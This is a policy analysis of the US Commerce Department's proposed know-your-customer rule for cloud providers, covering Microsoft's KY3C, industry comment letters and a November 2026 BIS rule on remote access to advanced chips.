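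President Biden's order 14110, of 30 October 2023, extended this to AI. Biden wanted cloud companies to report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, and to make sure their foreign resellers checked customers' identities. BIS drafted one rule to implement both orders.

### What a provider would have to do

Each cloud company would need a written customer identification program, and would start by separating American customers from foreign ones. American customers include citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law and anyone in the United States. If the customer and all its owners are American, the rest of the rule would not apply. The company would have to use "reasonable due diligence" to check any customer's claim to be American, so Americans would have to provide some information too.

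From a foreign customer, the company would collect at least:

- its name and the names of its owners;
- its address, and the places from which it will use the service;
- how it pays, such as a credit card number or cryptocurrency wallet;
- an email address and telephone number;
- the internet addresses from which it uses or manages the account, with the date and time of each visit.

An owner is anyone who holds at least a quarter of the customer or has "substantial control" over it, which is close to the test banks use. Unlike a bank, the cloud company would not need government identity numbers, because BIS thought verifying them was unnecessary and too burdensome. The company could check the other information with documents or by other means, as long as it formed a reasonable belief about who the customer was. It would also have to decide in advance when to refuse or close an account if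 it could not verify the customer, and keep its records for two years after the account was closed or last used.

Every year the company would have certified its program to the Commerce Department. The certification would have included the number of customers, a list of foreign resellers, and the number of foreign accounts still unverified, with a plan for each account. The department would therefore have learned how often checks failed, which Microsoft has not disclosed for its AI customers.

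A company could be exempted from most of these duties if it set up an abuse-deterrence program and the department approved it. The company would list warning signs of abuse, watch for them and respond, for example by suspending an account, instead of checking everyone's identity. The department would also consider whether the company cooperated with police and joined an industry group for sharing information about threats. It could withdraw the exemption at any time, and an exempt company would still have to report large AI training runs.

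A company that broke the rule would face a civil penalty of $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that was more. Wilful violations could bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

### A foreign training run

Suppose an AI developer in India wants to train a large model. It rents 25,000 advanced chips from a reseller in Japan, which gets them from an American cloud company. If each chip can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and achieves 40% of that, then:

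25,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second

After 116 days, or about ten million seconds, the developer has used 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

The Japanese reseller has the contract with the developer, so it would identify the developer and its owners. The American company would have to make sure the reseller had a proper program for this, and give the department a copy within ten days of a request. If the American company received evidence that the reseller was not doing the checks, it would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. Once it knew the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have 30 days to end the relationship.

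The training run might also require a report. BIS did not say how large a model had to be and left the department to publish the technical conditions later. If the department had chosen 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a threshold already in order 14110, this run would qualify. The reseller would report to the American company within 15 days of the deal, and the American company would report to the department within 30. The department would therefore normally hear about the run months before it ended.

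The report would identify the developer and give the expected amount of computing, the dates and the type of chip. It would also describe how the developer protected the finished model from theft, and any serious breaches in the past four years. Neither company would need permission for the run. The government could stop it only by using a separate power in the rule to restrict accounts linked to malicious cyber activity.

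If the developer started small but changed its plans during training, the report would be due once the American company had reason to believe that the model would qualify. BIS also treated deliberately avoiding the facts as knowing them. The form of payment would not matter, so a large training run would also count if the developer used computing credit that it had received as part of an investment by the American company.

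### Differences from KY3C

Under the proposal, the reseller, which has the direct relationship with the customer, does the check, and the cloud company must make sure that it does. Microsoft's July document left unclear who would check the customer.

But the proposed rule is narrower than KY3C. The small software firm with the chemistry assistant buys access to a finished model rather than renting servers to run its own software, so it would probably fall outside the rule's definition of infrastructure even if it were German. So would the laboratory that uses the assistant. KY3C covers access to models, at least for sensitive uses, and applies to American and foreign customers alike. It also borrows the idea of a risk profile from banking, whereas the information BIS wanted does not include what the customer plans to do.

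A company could therefore support KY3C and still think this rule a poor way to go about it.

### Microsoft in 2021 and 2024

Microsoft was sceptical about the first of the two orders long before it proposed KY3C. The Commerce Department requested comments on order 13984 in September 2021 and received 21. In *Cloud Service Providers Argue for 'Risk-Based Approach' To Prevent Abuse*, Friedman (2021) reported for the trade publication Inside Cybersecurity that Microsoft and Google Cloud stressed that their platforms were already secure and that regulation could do damage.

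BIS gave the cloud companies some of what they wanted by letting each provider design its own checks according to risk and by offering the exemption for abuse-deterrence programs.

Microsoft commented again on 29 April 2024, the last day for comments. It asked BIS to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" and reduce the information that providers would have to collect, according to *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024). Microsoft therefore supported know-your-customer rules, but in a narrower form than BIS had drafted. How much of the draft would have survived depends on which requirements Microsoft considered ineffective.

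Microsoft's two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the 2021 one concerned hackers renting servers and the 2023 one concerned the most capable AI models. BSA, a software trade association that lists Microsoft as a member, drew the same distinction in its comments. BSA (2024) wrote that know-your-customer requirements "can play an important role" if they focus on the most capable models, and asked the department to treat the two orders separately. BSA speaks for dozens of companies, so its requests are not necessarily Microsoft's, but they give a good idea of what large software companies disliked.

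| What BIS proposed | What BSA wanted |
|---|---|
| Keep records for two years | At most 90 days |
| Certify the program every year | Notify the department only of significant changes |
| Apply to the department for the abuse-deterrence exemption | Qualify by meeting set standards, such as ISO security certificates |
| Define large AI models later | Use a threshold such as 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
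| Cloud companies report foreign training runs | Foreign customers report their own runs |
| Civil and criminal penalties | Civil penalties only |

BSA also argued that finding out which customers were foreign would be difficult and expensive on a large scale, because it would probably go far beyond what companies already did. In practice, a company would have to check every customer, reading documents in many languages and looking up the owners of even well-known public companies.

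### Other comments on the proposal

BIS received 522 comments, according to the law firm Akin in *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Some commenters wanted BIS to drop the disclosure requirements, and others wanted the rule to cover fewer products and companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business lobby, went further than Microsoft or BSA by asking the government to revise or rescind order 13984 itself. It called know-your-customer rules costly and "ineffective at reducing abuse of IaaS at scale".

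BSA made the best argument for that view in 2021. Hackers who can attack from American servers, many of them backed by foreign governments, can also get around an identity check with stolen cards and false papers, while honest customers bear the burden of the checks. BIS knew of this objection but still thought the records worth having, because investigators often could not find out who had rented a server, especially through a foreign reseller. Even a customer who gives a false name leaves a payment and an internet address to trace. This is a reasonable case for the records as an aid to investigations, but a weaker one for them as a way to prevent attacks.

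The argument is much weaker for a large training run. At $2 per chip per hour, the Indian developer's run would cost about $140 million. A stolen credit card would not cover that, and a shell company spending that much over four months would be hard to overlook. The objection therefore applies mainly to the part of the proposal that came from order 13984, which is one reason to think BSA was right to want the orders kept separate.

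Several commenters preferred abuse-deterrence programs to identifying customers. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) wanted these programs to be the primary method, not just an exemption. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, saw promise in them but asked in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024) for minimum program content, time for companies to build the programs, and a fair procedure before the department withdrew an exemption. BSA had similar complaints, including that BIS set no deadline for deciding on an application.

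Monitoring makes sense for hacking, since a server that is attacking others shows signs of it no matter who rented it. Microsoft now monitors its ordinary AI customers in much the same way, without asking what they are building. But training a dangerous model looks like training any other, which probably explains why BIS would have required reports on training even from exempt companies.

**Privacy.** The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) raised concerns about making companies collect and disclose information about their users. Microsoft helped found this coalition of technology companies and human rights groups, so it again belonged to an organisation that criticised the draft. The Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, warned in *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024)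 that the rule also threatened free speech online.

BIS answered that many providers already collected this information. That is only partly convincing, because commenters had told the department in 2021 that providers normally asked for an email address and a means of payment, which is much less than BIS wanted.

BSA argued that the proposal conflicted with the Stored Communications Act. With a few exceptions, the Act bars a cloud company from giving the government a customer's records without a subpoena, court order or warrant. BIS wanted companies to send in names, payment details and internet addresses without any of these, and BSA thought none of the exceptions applied. One exception is the customer's consent, so a provider could perhaps make consent a condition of the contract, but it is uncertain whether a court would accept consent that the government had in effect required.

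BSA proposed that the foreign customer report the training run and that the cloud company check only that it had done so. This would also address BSA's complaint that cloud companies do not know how customers protect their models. But the government would depend on the honesty of the developers it was worried about. A cloud company could reduce this problem by comparing the customer's report with its own count of chips and hours, but BSA did not propose that.

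Akin also noted a concern that honest AI developers would move to cloud companies outside the United States. The risk of losing small customers is serious because they have many providers to choose from. A developer that needs 25,000 advanced chips has far fewer options.

### An unfinished rule

Akin expected BIS to issue a final rule, but the rule was still a proposal in March 2025, when the policy database AGORA collected the text for *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). There is no sign that the Commerce Department has finalised or formally withdrawn it since.

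By then the proposal had lost one of its two legal bases. President Trump revoked order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. That order had called for the reports on AI training and explicitly required making foreign resellers check identities. Order 13984, which Trump had signed himself, separately authorized the identity checks on foreign customers and the power to restrict accounts. It also mentions verifying "sub-lessees", so BIS might still be able to justify some duties for resellers. But if the department finished the rule on that basis alone, the Indian developer might have to identify itself and nobody would have to report its training run. The rule would then lack the part closest to Microsoft's proposals on highly capable models.

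### The November 2026 export rule

In November 2026 BIS again addressed remote access to American chips, this time through export controls. It announced the new rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence". The rule aims to stop companies from avoiding chip export limits by renting the same chips in a third country.

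The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips arrive.

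"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, which many developers have used for training, has a score of about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At the efficiency assumed for the Indian developer, 760 chips would take about ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The new rule therefore applies to much smaller amounts of computing power than the threshold BSA suggested in 2024.

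Under the new rule, the owner's location matters more than the size of the training run. The Indian developer's use of chips in Norway, for example, does not count towards the limit if the developer is independent, but the same chips would take the data centre far over the limit if its parent company is in Shenzhen, even if it did not use them to train a model. Data-centre operators therefore have a strong reason to find out who ultimately owns their customers. Under the 2024 proposal they would have collected the names of individual owners, but now they need to trace the chain of parent companies. Morrison Foerster advises them to review their customer checks, although BIS has not prescribed a customer identification program.

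The new rule is also harsher on customers. In 2024 BIS mostly wanted to know who was training large models, but a Chinese-owned customer may now lose access if the government refuses a licence. However, the rule does not cover customers from most other countries, or people who use a finished model in ways that KY3C would count as sensitive.

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January. Microsoft does not appear to have commented publicly on the rule in the first weeks after its publication.
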